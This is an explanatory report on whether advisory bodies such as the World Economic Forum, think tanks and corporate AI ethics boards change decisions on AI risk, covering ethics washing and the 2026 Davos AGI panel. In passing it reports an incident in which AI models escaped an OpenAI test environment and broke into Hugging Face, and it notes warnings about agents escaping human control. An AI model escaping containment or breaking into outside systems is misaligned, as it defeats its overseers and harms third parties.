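# Davos panels, think tanks and AI ethics committees: what they have produced on AI risk and whether it changes decisions

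## What are these bodies, and what would count as effective?

Many organisations hold meetings, publish assessments and make recommendations about the risks of artificial intelligence without having the power to decide anything about it. Some are famous, like the World Economic Forum, which holds its annual meeting at Davos in Switzerland. Others are committees that few people outside one ministry or company have heard of. Most are advisory, meaning that the people they advise are free to ignore them. AI companies decide what to build and when to release it, and governments decide what rules the companies must follow.

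People have long asked whether expert advice achieves anything, and much of the best evidence comes from outside AI. Wide readership and a high rate of accepted recommendations don't show that advice changed any decisions, though people often cite them as if they did. A company can accept most of a board's advice while doing almost exactly what it had planned.

### The kinds of body

The World Economic Forum, a foundation with more than 1,000 employees, mainly brings decision-makers together to talk. The Forum's *Our institutional framework* (2026) describes its role as facilitating "shared understanding". Its income includes membership, partnership and registration fees as well as donations, according to the Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026).

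Governments also hold summits on AI. The United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and others followed in Seoul, Paris and India. These summits typically produce a declaration and some voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law enforces.

The Bletchley summit also produced a panel of experts who summarise the scientific evidence for governments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) carries out the mandate that leaders gave there. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it, and staff of the UK's AI Security Institute work in the secretariat. The report makes no specific policy recommendations. The United Nations now has its own panel of forty experts, who must report every year. It is designed to be independent of companies, governments and the UN itself,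 although negotiators fought over how far governments should stay out, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

Think tanks research policy and try to get their proposals adopted. *Whose Bright Idea Was That?* (Bressan and Hoxtell, 2023) puts their number worldwide in the thousands or even tens of thousands. An AI ethics board is a standing group meant to promote ethical conduct in an organisation that builds or uses AI. Governments and international organisations appoint similar committees to advise on public policy. In October 2023 the UN launched its High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose 39 experts made recommendations on international governance, according to *Generative AI and the transformation of Work in Latin America* (2025).

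| Kind of body | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it produces | Whom it addresses | Formal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convening body (World Economic Forum) | Its own trustees | Members, partners, donors | Meetings, reports, joint projects | Business and political leaders | None |
| Government summit (Bletchley Park) | The host government | Mainly the host | Declarations, voluntary commitments | Governments and AI companies | None, unless governments legislate afterwards |
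| Scientific assessment panel (*International AI Safety Report*) | Governments and international organisations, in varying ways | Mainly public funds | Summaries of evidence | Governments | None |
| Think tank (RAND) | Its own board | Governments, foundations, companies, donors | Studies and policy proposals | Officials, legislators, the press | None |
| Company ethics board (Microsoft's Aether committee) | The company | The company | Advice and reviews | Management or directors | Usually none; Meta's Oversight Board can bind Meta on items of content |
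| Public ethics committee (UN High-level Advisory Body) | A government or international organisation | Mainly public funds | Opinions and recommendations | Governments and public agencies | Usually advice only |

The last column is nearly empty, but the bodies differ a good deal in their access. A company supplies its ethics board's members, money and audience. The board may see a product before the public does, and the company can dissolve it. A ministry usually cannot close a think tank, but does not have to give one access.

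### What they mean by "AI risk"

"AI risk" covers everything from biased hiring software and lost jobs to fraud, cyberattacks, help with building weapons and the loss of human control over AI systems. Few bodies deal with the whole range. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. The 2025 edition of their report also addressed bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the 2026 edition leaves to other assessments. *Astra* (2026), a classification of AI risks in India's digital public services, has 37 classes of risk and deliberately excludes existential catastrophe and economy-wide job losses. The World Economic Forum's yearly ranking of global risks lists misinformation and cyber insecurity separately from "adverse outcomes of AI".

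Researchers divide along similar lines. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) lists discrimination and misinformation among the risks for AI ethics, and dangers in fields like biochemistry and nuclear power among those for AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that many people define AI safety as concerning only or mainly catastrophic harm. A government that regulates hiring software has therefore acted on AI risk as some of these bodies understand it but not as others do, so anyone who claims that advice on AI risk worked has to specify which risk.

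### From output to outcome

In its simplest form, the path from a report to a safer world has four steps: an output, its uptake, a changed decision and a changed outcome. Each step needs its own evidence.

Outputs are reports, meetings and recommendations. A copy or an attendance list is enough to prove they exist, which may be why organisations are so keen to count them. Most of the think tanks Bressan and Hoxtell interviewed track mainly or only inputs and outputs, such as money raised, publications and media appearances. None claimed to have a measurement system they found useful across the board.

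Uptake is the visible use of a body's work by a decision-maker, such as a citation, an accepted recommendation or a copied sentence. Researchers can count it because the evidence is usually a public document, but uptake alone does not show that the work changed the decision. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Love of 854 US federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, which Love attributes to their building a record they could defend in court.

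Politicians have their own reasons to cite research. The political scientist Boswell describes officials who value it because it bolsters their credibility. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) found that congressional committees draw more on left-leaning think tanks when Democrats hold the majority and more on right-leaning ones when Republicans do. That pattern fits committees seeking support for what they already believe, but the think tanks could also have shaped those beliefs.

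A changed decision is harder to show, because it requires evidence of what the decision-maker would have done without the advice. The difference between that and the actual decision is the body's counterfactual influence. A draft dated before the advice arrived helps, as does a release schedule or a set of similar decisions made without advice. One think tank in Bressan and Hoxtell's study asks its staff to rate each activity by whether it gave the target new knowledge, changed the target's attitude or led to action. The scale is useful because an official can read a report, agree with it and still vote as before. But the staff are grading their own work, as the think tank concedes, and an action it wanted may have had another cause.

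A changed decision may not change the outcome. A company may delay a product for three months and release it unchanged, and a legislature may pass a law that nobody enforces. Showing that an outcome changed requires data on the harm in question, such as how many people lost money to AI-written scams, and a credible estimate of what the number would have been without the decision. For rare or future catastrophes such data do not exist, so the most anyone can show is that a decision reduced something believed to make the catastrophe more likely.

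### Why attribution is hard

It is difficult to credit a change to any one actor, which evaluators call the attribution problem. Self-reports do little to solve it. *Think Tanks and Impact* (On Think Tanks, 2025) reports that 77% of think tanks in a 2024 survey said they had directly influenced specific policy outcomes in the previous five years. The survey did not link this claim to how the think tanks measured or proved their influence.

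Secrecy is one reason influence is hard to judge. Much advice passes in confidential meetings, some governments disclose little about how they make policy, and the minutes of a company's ethics board belong to the company. Secrecy can hide real influence, so a thin public record does not show that a body failed. It also lets people claim influence with little evidence. Bressan and Hoxtell mention researchers who took credit for a policy because they happened to be in the room when officials decided on it. A more scrupulous think tank in the same study had organised a debate with an unpopular candidate in a local election, and when the candidate won, it did not feel able to take full credit.

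Officials often receive the same proposal from several bodies, which makes the influence of each one harder to measure. Suppose five think tanks urge a government to make companies report serious AI accidents, and the government agrees. If any four would have been enough, removing one changes nothing. Each therefore has a counterfactual influence of zero, even though the five together produced the law and all of them will list it in their annual reports. In such a case it makes more sense to ask about the influence of the whole group.

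Bodies also tend to recommend what is already likely to happen. They want decision-makers to listen, and a proposal that already has support in the ministry is more likely to be accepted. Acceptance rates can therefore overstate a body's influence. *When Will They Listen?*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, itself a think tank, found that US agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised about economically important rules. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests for substantive changes succeeded significantly less often, so an adviser could raise its acceptance rate by asking for clearer wording.

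A related worry is that someone else would have made the same proposal a little later. On Think Tanks complains that people who measure influence rarely consider what would have happened if a think tank had not done its study. The complaint is fair, but a body that brings a safety rule forward by two years has still had an effect, even if the rule was bound to come.

An evaluator writing in On Think Tanks' *Say it with confidence* concludes that "attribution is a mirage". That is close to right for a large statute that hundreds of people worked on. *The challenges and approaches of measuring research impact and influence* explains that experiments rarely suit the study of policy influence because an acceptable counterfactual is so hard to establish. Tran and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Carpenter, point out that a rule matching one group's wishes does not prove that the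 group captured the regulator. But for a much smaller decision, such as whether a company releases one product on a scheduled date, an investigator with access to the files can often do better than guess at what influenced it.

### An invented example

Imagine a company whose ethics board asks for a delay in 20 product launches over some period. The company delays 12 of them. In 9 of those 12 cases it would have delayed anyway, because the software was not ready. The numbers are made up, but the arithmetic applies to any advisory body:

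- Acceptance rate: 12 ÷ 20 = 60%.
- Counterfactual influence: (12 − 9) ÷ 20 = 3 ÷ 20 = 15%.

An outsider who reads the company's annual ethics report sees the 60%. To work out the 15%, they would also need to know that 9 launches would have been late anyway, which is harder to establish. Engineering logs might show which launches were already slipping before the board met. Without those logs, one could look at similar products that the board never discussed. If 45% of those ran late, then about 9 of the 20 would probably have run late without the board. That estimate would be too low if the board picked the products most likely to slip, and the board's true influence would then be below 15%.

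A second imaginary company has a board that also asks for 20 delays. Management grants only 5, all for products that were ready to ship, so the board's acceptance rate and counterfactual influence are both 25%. This board changed more launches than the first company's board, even though management refused it more often.

Neither percentage measures how much the delays mattered. The 3 launches might include the only dangerous product of the year, or they might be trivial. Both figures also omit projects that employees dropped early because they expected the board to object, since those never reach the list of 20.

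### Indirect effects

A body can have influence without changing any particular decision. The sociologist Carol Weiss argued in 1977 that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems" (quoted in Conaway). In her account, which the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) sets out at length, ideas gradually affect how officials define problems and which options they consider. Weiss did not think this was always good, because many of the ideas that spread are oversimplified or wrong. A body may therefore have great influence of this kind and do harm.

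Setting the agenda is one such effect. Showing it requires evidence that legislators or executives began discussing a subject only after a body raised it, and that no accident or news story explains the timing. The second condition is harder to meet because AI is in the news almost every day.

These bodies also spread vocabulary. The evidence for this is a distinctive term or definition that appears in a body's report and later in a draft law or company policy; common words are weak evidence. The Bletchley Declaration located particular safety risks at the "frontier" of AI, and Bengio and colleagues cite it when they limit their 2026 edition to risks arising at the frontier of AI capabilities. This shows that one advisory process borrowed from another. A researcher would need to search earlier documents to find where the word came from, and later ones to show that it changed what any government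 did.

Some people who work for these bodies later hold power themselves. Kim and colleagues note that think tanks in the United States help to staff administrations. Career records can document these moves, but they can't show whether the training affected people's later decisions, because those who join a think tank on AI policy may have been heading for government anyway. Testing that would require comparing their decisions with those of colleagues in similar posts who had not worked at a think tank.

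Finally, a report can give an argument to someone inside a company or ministry who already wanted to act but was losing the internal debate. The National Research Council lists this among the tactical uses of research, and adds that opponents find a case based on evidence harder to ignore. The best proof that a report was used this way is in internal memos and emails, when a court case or public inquiry makes them public. Interviews can also help, particularly with the opponents who lost, because they have little reason to exaggerate the report's influence.

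## What does it mean to call such work ceremonial, and how could one tell?

People who call AI ethics boards and principles ceremonial may mean that the work has no effect on what companies build, that companies do it for show, or that it does harm by taking the place of regulation. Often they mean all three. Each claim needs different evidence, and the first is in some tension with the third, because an ethics board that keeps regulators away has had a considerable effect.

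### Where the charge comes from

In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) argued that policymakers who couldn't agree on laws for new technology were turning to ethics as the soft option. He wrote, "In this world, 'ethics' is the new 'industry self-regulation.'" One of his examples was a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team who repeatedly told a conference how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and she blamed the British government for that.

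Wagner's other example was the European Commission, which planned to base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asked why the Commission didn't simply apply the Charter to digital technology. Under the guidelines, someone whose rights were violated by a company would have no legal recourse. He expected the Commission to legislate only after frequent and well-publicised violations.

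Wagner conceded that ethics is more than a way to evade the law, and set out six minimum criteria for commitments worth taking seriously. An organisation should involve the people affected early, accept independent external oversight, and explain its decisions openly. It should also justify its choice of standards, never substitute ethics for fundamental rights, and state what happens when its commitments conflict with the law. Outsiders can check much of this, but the criteria mostly concern procedure, and a company could meet all six and still release what it had planned.

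Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, went further and called AI principles meaningless, because words like "fairness" and "sustainability" are vague enough to fit almost any product; even the oil and gas industry promotes AI in the name of sustainability. He called them isolated, because the industry and the degree courses that train its workers largely ignore ethics, and toothless, because breaking them carries no penalty. In his view they are also a "dangerous distraction" that draws money and expertise away from better work, such as auditing AI systems and documenting the data behind them.

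The idea dates back at least to *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), in which the sociologists Meyer and Rowan distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its offices, programmes and policies) from what its people do all day. Organisations adopt structures that society considers proper because these bring legitimacy and resources, whether or not they improve the work. When a structure gets in the way of the work, the organisation keeps both but separates them, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. It also avoids inspections that would expose the gap. Hospitals, they wrote, "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore information on cure rates.

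Applied to AI, the theory predicts that a company will create an ethics board once respectable companies are expected to have one, keep the board away from release decisions, and publish the number of reviews rather than the number of products that changed. The think tanks that track their publications more closely than their effects would also fit the pattern, although the difficulty of measuring effects explains this equally well.

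Meyer and Rowan described the good faith that ceremony generates as "in no way fraudulent", because people who commit themselves to the facade also commit themselves to making things work behind it. They took no position on whether decoupled organisations are less effective overall. Citing their article as proof that ethics boards are a fraud misuses it.

### Does the work have no effect?

To call such work ceremonial is to claim that decisions would have been the same without it. Munn reports one experiment that bears on this claim. McNamara and colleagues explicitly instructed software engineering students and professional developers to consider the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, and found no discernible difference from a control group. Munn also cites interviews by Vakkuri and colleagues at five companies developing AI. Every participant agreed that ethics was important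 but said their development practices did not take it into account.

The experiment is good evidence that showing people a code does little, but it didn't test a committee that examines a particular product and asks for changes. Munn's evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one in his title. Broader verdicts tend to rest on judgement from experience rather than measurement. For example, Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach, who know the field well and are senior fellows at the Carnegie Council, a non-profit that works on ethics in international affairs, wrote in 2021 that few AI ethics initiatives had "managed to make any real impact".

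### Do companies do it for show?

This claim is about motive, so the best evidence would be internal emails, minutes or testimony from the people who set the body up. A general claim about motive is probably false. Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, interviewed people in industry, activists and scholars, and found that firms vary considerably in how they use ethics.

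Public suspicion can't establish what AI companies intend. In a 2026 US survey, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43% of respondents thought the regulations AI companies propose for their own industry are mainly designed to benefit the companies, while only 9% thought they are mainly designed to protect the public. Respondents may well be right, but they have no special knowledge of the companies' intentions.

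Some individual cases are clear. In *When There's no Fun in Funding*, Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues describe a law professor they call Sarah, whose story is based on a real case. She refused to be the ethics adviser to a research project on digital surveillance because she thought the project went against legal norms and was problematic for human rights. A few months later she learned that the project had won its grant and that the applicants had listed her as ethics adviser anyway. In a comment on the article, Paula Boddington, who has written a book on AI ethics, recalls taking a job on the ethics of an EU-funded genomics project almost 20 years earlier. The research was already under way, there was basically nothing to do, and she spent three years making up tasks.

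Such stories prove that the practice exists, but not how common it is. Herzog and colleagues add that the ethicist may not know it is happening. A company might fund a university chair because it foresees a controversy, and applicants for the post would have no way of finding out the reason.

The motive for creating a board also matters less than critics suppose. Members of a board created for publicity may take their work seriously and stop something dangerous, and managers may ignore a board that was created sincerely.

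### Does it forestall regulation?

Here a critic needs evidence that the voluntary work led voters or officials to demand less regulation, and that the regulation they gave up would have done more good. The best evidence on the first point comes from environmental policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments in which relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes by firms dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking much stricter government rules.

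The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. An earlier version of the study, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz's 2017 working paper, reported the effect only when nearly all companies took part. One company's ethics board is therefore unlikely to put voters off regulation, though a pledge signed by all the leading AI developers is more likely to.

In Egorov and Harstad's (2017) formal model of regulation, self-regulation and boycotts, firms that face an active regulator regulate themselves to pre-empt it, which benefits them and leaves activists worse off. Self-regulation in the model saves administrative costs but also causes delays. The model offers a reason why a company might behave this way, but it is not evidence that any AI company has.

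Voluntary action can also have the opposite effect. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports two studies in which announced changes to corporate practice could increase public support for laws requiring the same practice, though the effects depended on people's politics. This may be because the announcement alerts people to a problem they hadn't thought needed a law.

The European Union passed its Artificial Intelligence Act after the episode Wagner criticised, so ethics guidelines did not prevent legislation there, though they might have delayed it. In the United States, years of corporate ethics work have not satisfied the public. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% of respondents to a 2026 survey said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The companies may still have reassured legislators,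 who matter more. The claim that ethics work displaces AI regulation is plausible, and I expect some lobbyist has tried it, but the experimental support comes from another industry.

### Defining ethics washing

Critics usually use the term "ethics washing", by analogy with greenwashing, for the gap between ethical talk and conduct. The Carnegie Council defines it as "feigning ethical consideration" to improve how others see a person or organisation. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, applies the term where ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". The Carnegie Council's definition depends on intent, which outsiders can rarely establish.

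*How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) reviews the academic definitions of ethics washing and finds that all of them combine a signal of commitment to ethics with either bad intentions or bad behaviour. The paper bases its own definition on behaviour, because outsiders can observe it. An organisation is ethics washing if it signals a commitment to ethics without acting in ways that sufficiently match the signal. This definition can apply to a company whose managers are sincere, but not to one that behaves terribly without ever advertising its ethics.

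Researchers can compare what companies promised with what they did. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies this way, and the results ranged from 13.3% to 83.3%. It is harder to decide how closely conduct must match a promise. Biddle and colleagues suggest weighing the size of the gap and the harm it could cause, so that overstating safety tests on a system that could lead to false arrests would count for more than ordinary exaggeration. They don't set a threshold, so two investigators with the same facts could reach different verdicts.

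### When does an ethics office have power?

Biddle and colleagues focus on symbolic ethics offices, which organisations advertise as promoting ethical values but which do not promote them. An "office" can be a team, a committee or an outside council. Their central claim is that an office is more than symbolic if and only if it has power, or counterfactual influence, meaning the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do.

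They take their conditions for power from a 1971 theory of organisations by Hickson and colleagues. An office must meet all three to some degree:

- It copes with uncertainty that matters to the organisation. An AI company can't be sure how a system will affect people, or how users and regulators will react, and the office helps to manage this by influencing what the company develops and releases.
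- It is hard to replace. Its members understand ethics, know enough about AI to spot the technical choices that matter, and can work with engineers. The company couldn't easily find that combination elsewhere.
- It is central. Its work connects with that of other units, and the company's main work would quickly suffer if the office stopped.

By this standard, Google's short-lived outside council of 2019 was symbolic. Biddle and colleagues also note that several technology companies have closed ethics offices without apparent disruption, which they take as evidence that the offices weren't central.

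If a company runs smoothly after closing its ethics office, that is weak evidence that the office was ceremonial. Closing an office that held back dangerous products may make the company work faster, so operations could run smoothly whether the office had blocked a great deal or done nothing. To tell which, an investigator would have to look at what the company released afterwards.

Closing such an office hurts the company only if somebody punishes it for what the office would have prevented, so outside pressure is very important to the theory. Customers and campaigners can apply it through purchases, protests and demands for certification. Governments can apply it through laws such as the EU's AI Act, which bans some systems and requires checks on others before sale. Powerful people in or around the company, such as senior managers, large investors or staff who are hard to replace, can also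 apply it by threatening to leave or withdraw money.

All of this is hard to keep up. Campaigners have limited funds and can't see inside companies, politicians may depend on technology firms for campaign money, and well-meaning executives have financial interests of their own. An office can therefore lose its power without any change to its charter. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) describes a similar decline, in which formal oversight survives but loses influence as competition intensifies. For example, reviews get less time, or staff lose the ability to challenge a release. Frimpong studied Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft through governance documents, public statements and reports, which are weak evidence about internal decisions. Still, the possibility of such a decline is a good reason to reassess any ethics office after a year or two.

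### What should an investigator ask?

Biddle and colleagues offer questions for journalists, auditors, regulators and researchers, in three groups:

- Is it a genuine ethics office? Investigators should ask which values it promotes, whether it turns them into specific requirements for research and development teams, and whether staff can report problems in confidence.
- Does it have power? They should ask what would go wrong without it, which projects need its approval, whether it can refuse, whether it ever has, and whether other units comply.
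- Who can monitor what? They should ask about its budget, its size relative to the development teams, who can dismiss its members, and whether employees may criticise the company freely.

The questions about genuineness matter because power alone wouldn't show whether an office does its job. An office that is very good at calming journalists could cope with uncertainty, be hard to replace and be central to a company under attack without improving any product.

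Asking whether the office has ever refused a project is probably the most revealing test, because the answer concerns an actual decision. But an office that has never refused a project may still have deterred some.

Companies may decline to answer questions about their ethics work. Biddle and colleagues argue that a company that advertises its ethics is obliged to answer them in good faith, so evasion gives outsiders a reason to suspect ethics washing, though the suspicion could be mistaken. Meyer and Rowan's theory gives this suspicion some support, since decoupled organisations avoid inspection, but companies also keep secrets to protect products and on legal advice. Silence should count against a company, though much less than a record of ignored recommendations.

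### Offices with power that still mislead

An organisation can have a powerful ethics office and still be ethics washing. Biddle and colleagues describe three ways such an organisation can mislead the public. One is to under-resource the office, so that it acts on its values but is too small for the company. It might, for instance, make systems easier to explain but lack the staff to deal with anything else the company advertises.

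A selectively committed office enforces its rules until they become inconvenient. It might require an ethical review before every release, then skip the review for one product because a deadline is close. Counting reviews would hardly reveal this, because a company that reviewed 95 of 100 products would have an excellent record on paper even if the other five were the most dangerous.

A co-opted office uses its power to help wrongdoers. Biddle and colleagues imagine one that makes sure research subjects give informed consent but covers up misconduct that would damage the organisation's finances and reputation. Giving such an office more power makes matters worse, so it is important that outsiders can examine its work.

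### Which defences hold up?

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns that disgust with ethics washing has led critics to trivialise ethics itself. They treat moral philosophy as a public relations strategy, a rival to political organising, or ivory-tower theorising. Bietti regards it as a way to investigate which policies are better, including whether a company should regulate itself at all. Bietti is right, and Munn's concern for the people AI harms depends on such moral judgements. But this defence of moral inquiry doesn't justify an ethics committee that its company ignores.

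Defenders of ethical guidelines reply that Munn picked the vague ones. Some guidelines contain dozens of specific requirements, and some tell developers to choose between conflicting aims and publish their choice. Many already call for the audits and consultation that Munn proposes as alternatives. This is a good answer to the charge that principles are meaningless. The defenders answer the charge of toothlessness by saying that missing enforcement should be added, perhaps by building guidelines into standards and laws. They thereby concede that guidelines alone may not bind anyone, and a precise requirement doesn't prove that developers follow it.

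Ethicists who join a company's project often argue that they can make a difference from inside, or that someone worse would take their place. Herzog and colleagues reply that this reasoning could justify taking part in almost anything, and that academics should agree on where to draw the line. The warning is sound, but the ethicist's claim is sometimes true, depending on what the company would have done without that person.

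In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, a comment published by the University of Oxford in 2026, Harcourt condemns ethics washing, which he compares to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor. He also warns against "us-washing", his word for blaming AI in order to flatter ourselves. He argues that consumers had an appetite for treating people as instruments long before chatbots. This doesn't justify a symbolic ethics office, but it may limit what market pressure can achieve, because customers who like a product may not want an ethics office to change it.

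The strongest objection to the power test is that it is too demanding. An ethics office might do nothing but put up flyers about social responsibility, and some researchers who read them might consider harms they would otherwise have missed. Biddle and colleagues accept that this could happen but still call the office merely performative. That reply doesn't work, because they defined a symbolic office as one that fails to promote ethical values, and this one promotes them a little. Power may be enough to show that a genuine ethics office is more than symbolic, but an office can do some good without it. A company that defends a powerless office on these grounds should have to show that its flyers changed something, particularly since McNamara and colleagues found no discernible effect when they told developers directly to consider a code of ethics.

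## What has the World Economic Forum produced on AI risk?

The World Economic Forum can't delay an AI product or pass a law, so it can affect AI risk only through the people it brings together and the reports it publishes. Its work on AI includes popular panels, a yearly survey of global risks, an expert council on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match humans at any mental task) and an alliance with hundreds of member organisations, but it is much harder to find a decision that any of this work changed.

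### How Davos works

The Forum decides whom to invite to Davos. The Nation Thailand's *WEF 2026 opens in Davos* (2026) reported that nearly 3,000 people from more than 130 countries were expected in January 2026. They included more than 400 political leaders and 830 chief executives and chairs, according to the World Economic Forum's *How Davos dialogue delivers* (2026).

The annual fees companies pay to attend typically start at around $75,000 and rise to $758,000 for "strategic partners", and each delegate's badge reportedly costs up to $35,000 more, according to Fortune (2026). A strategic partner sending four executives could therefore pay 758,000 + 4 × 35,000 = $898,000, excluding hotels. Around 2020, members and partners were contributing more than 300 million Swiss francs, according to Swissinfo's *Ten questions about the World Economic Forum*.

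Business leaders also chair the Forum's board. The co-chairs are Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, and André Hoffmann, vice-chairman of the drug company Roche. They will stay until Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, takes over in March 2027, according to Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026).

The Forum streams many sessions and posts the recordings. But McKinsey's *What is Davos?* notes that the meeting is at least as famous for networking in corridors, hotel suites and restaurants. Nobody publishes minutes of those conversations. Companies and other groups also hold their own events in town that week, so remarks "at Davos", which are not binding, may come from a Forum panel, a talk sponsored by Google or a speech at AI House, a separate venue.

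### "The Day After AGI"

The best-known AI session of 2026 took place on 20 January. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) lists its slot as 30 minutes. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, questioned Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind. She had interviewed them both in Paris the year before, and began by asking whether they stood by what they had said there.

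Amodei had predicted that by 2026 or 2027 a model would match Nobel laureates across many fields. He told Beddoes that this prediction probably wouldn't be far off, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He reasoned that models good at coding and AI research help build the next generation of models, which are even better at both. Some of his engineers had already stopped writing code themselves, and he thought models might be doing most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. Making chips and training models would still take time, but he found it very hard to see the whole process taking longer than a few years.

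Hassabis kept to his estimate of a 50% chance that a system with all the cognitive abilities of a human would exist by the end of the decade. He agreed that coding and mathematics were easier to automate, partly because the answers can be verified. In the natural sciences, testing a prediction may require an experiment. He also thought that AI could not yet come up with important questions or theories, and that one or two ingredients might still be missing.

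Amodei and Hassabis mostly agreed on risk. Amodei worried about losing control of autonomous systems smarter than any human, about individuals using AI for bioterrorism, about authoritarian governments, about jobs, and about dangers nobody has thought of yet, but he was sceptical that humanity is doomed. Hassabis believed researchers could solve the technical safety problems if they had enough time and worked together, but feared that competing projects would race each other instead.

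Hassabis said a slightly slower pace of AI development might be good, so that society could get this right, but that it would require coordination. He also wanted international cooperation on minimum safety standards. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline to his own. When Beddoes told Amodei he could just slow down, he said he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get.

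He proposed ending sales of advanced chips to China. Competition would then be between him and Hassabis, he said, and he was very confident that the two of them could work it out. He compared selling the chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) opened with the comparison. Neither man promised that his company would do anything differently.

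### Did anything follow from it?

Both men later asked publicly for a slowdown. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a US standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch, and suggested the leading companies could coordinate a slowdown if the body found major risks, as Semafor reported. On 12 September Amodei wrote that the industry must improve AI more slowly. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, lists Amodei's three steps: outside evaluators inside AI companies, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and cooperation with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

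The dates don't support crediting Davos with the two rivals' calls for a slowdown, although both made them within eight months of agreeing on stage there that slower would be better. Amodei wrote in September that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that the risks required more prudence, which points to the spring or summer rather than January. He discussed an incident in which AI models had escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code.

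Other pressures had built up by then. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* mentions an earlier call by Anthropic in June, a petition signed by more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, and a researcher who had quit Anthropic that week after accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The article does not mention Davos.

The panel might still have mattered if saying in public that slower would be better made it harder to refuse to slow down later, but Amodei would have been on record within a week anyway. He had already written a long essay on the risks of AI during a holiday, and he published it on 26 January, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026). The Forum didn't need to introduce the two men either, since Amodei mentioned on stage that they had discussed these risks many times.

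In September, Amodei announced that Anthropic had decided to give a team of outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he would commit to similar oversight. I see no sign that the Davos panel led to either decision, and it probably made almost no difference to them. Private conversations during the week of the panel could have had more effect, but I know of no evidence that they did.

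Another weakness of relying on what executives say at such events is that they may change roles. Hassabis moved from chief executive of Google DeepMind to chairman in August, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). If he had made a firm promise in January, keeping it would now depend partly on someone else.

Convening bodies are best at attracting attention, and this session did, but attention can distort what people said. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reported that Amodei expected AI to replace the work of all software developers within a year and half of white-collar jobs to disappear within five. In the transcript, Amodei said that models "might" be doing most or all of software engineers' work in six to twelve months, and his prediction about job losses concerned entry-level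 jobs. He may have put it more strongly elsewhere in Davos, but a legislator who read only the news would have come away with a bolder forecast than the session's audience heard.

### Other sessions

Opinion across Davos ranged more widely than on that one stage. At AI House, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun argued that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, would never reach humanlike intelligence because they can't predict the consequences of actions in the physical world. He complained that everyone in Silicon Valley was pursuing the same approach. Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal warned that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, may threaten the security of private apps.

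The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned against making AI seem too human, because people may overestimate what it understands. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wanted societies to prepare ways of correcting failures, because nobody has experience of living alongside AI. Digital Watch's *Davos 2026 reveals competing visions for AI* (2026) presents these warnings alongside Microsoft head Satya Nadella's case for AI that delivers tangible benefits. An audience could learn a good deal from these views, but the speakers were not negotiating anything.

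Earlier meetings were similar. In January 2024 Altman told a Davos panel that he sympathised with the public's nervousness about companies like his. A year later, at a session called "The Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence?", Bengio warned that AI agents could escape human control, while Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, was much more confident that people could control them.

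That 2025 panel was arguably a better debate about risk than the more famous one in 2026. Bengio and Ng disagreed about how dangerous the technology was. In 2026, Amodei and Hassabis were both building it and differed mainly over how soon it would arrive, and much of the challenge came from Beddoes. I know of no company or government decision that anyone has traced to either earlier session.

### The Global Risks Report

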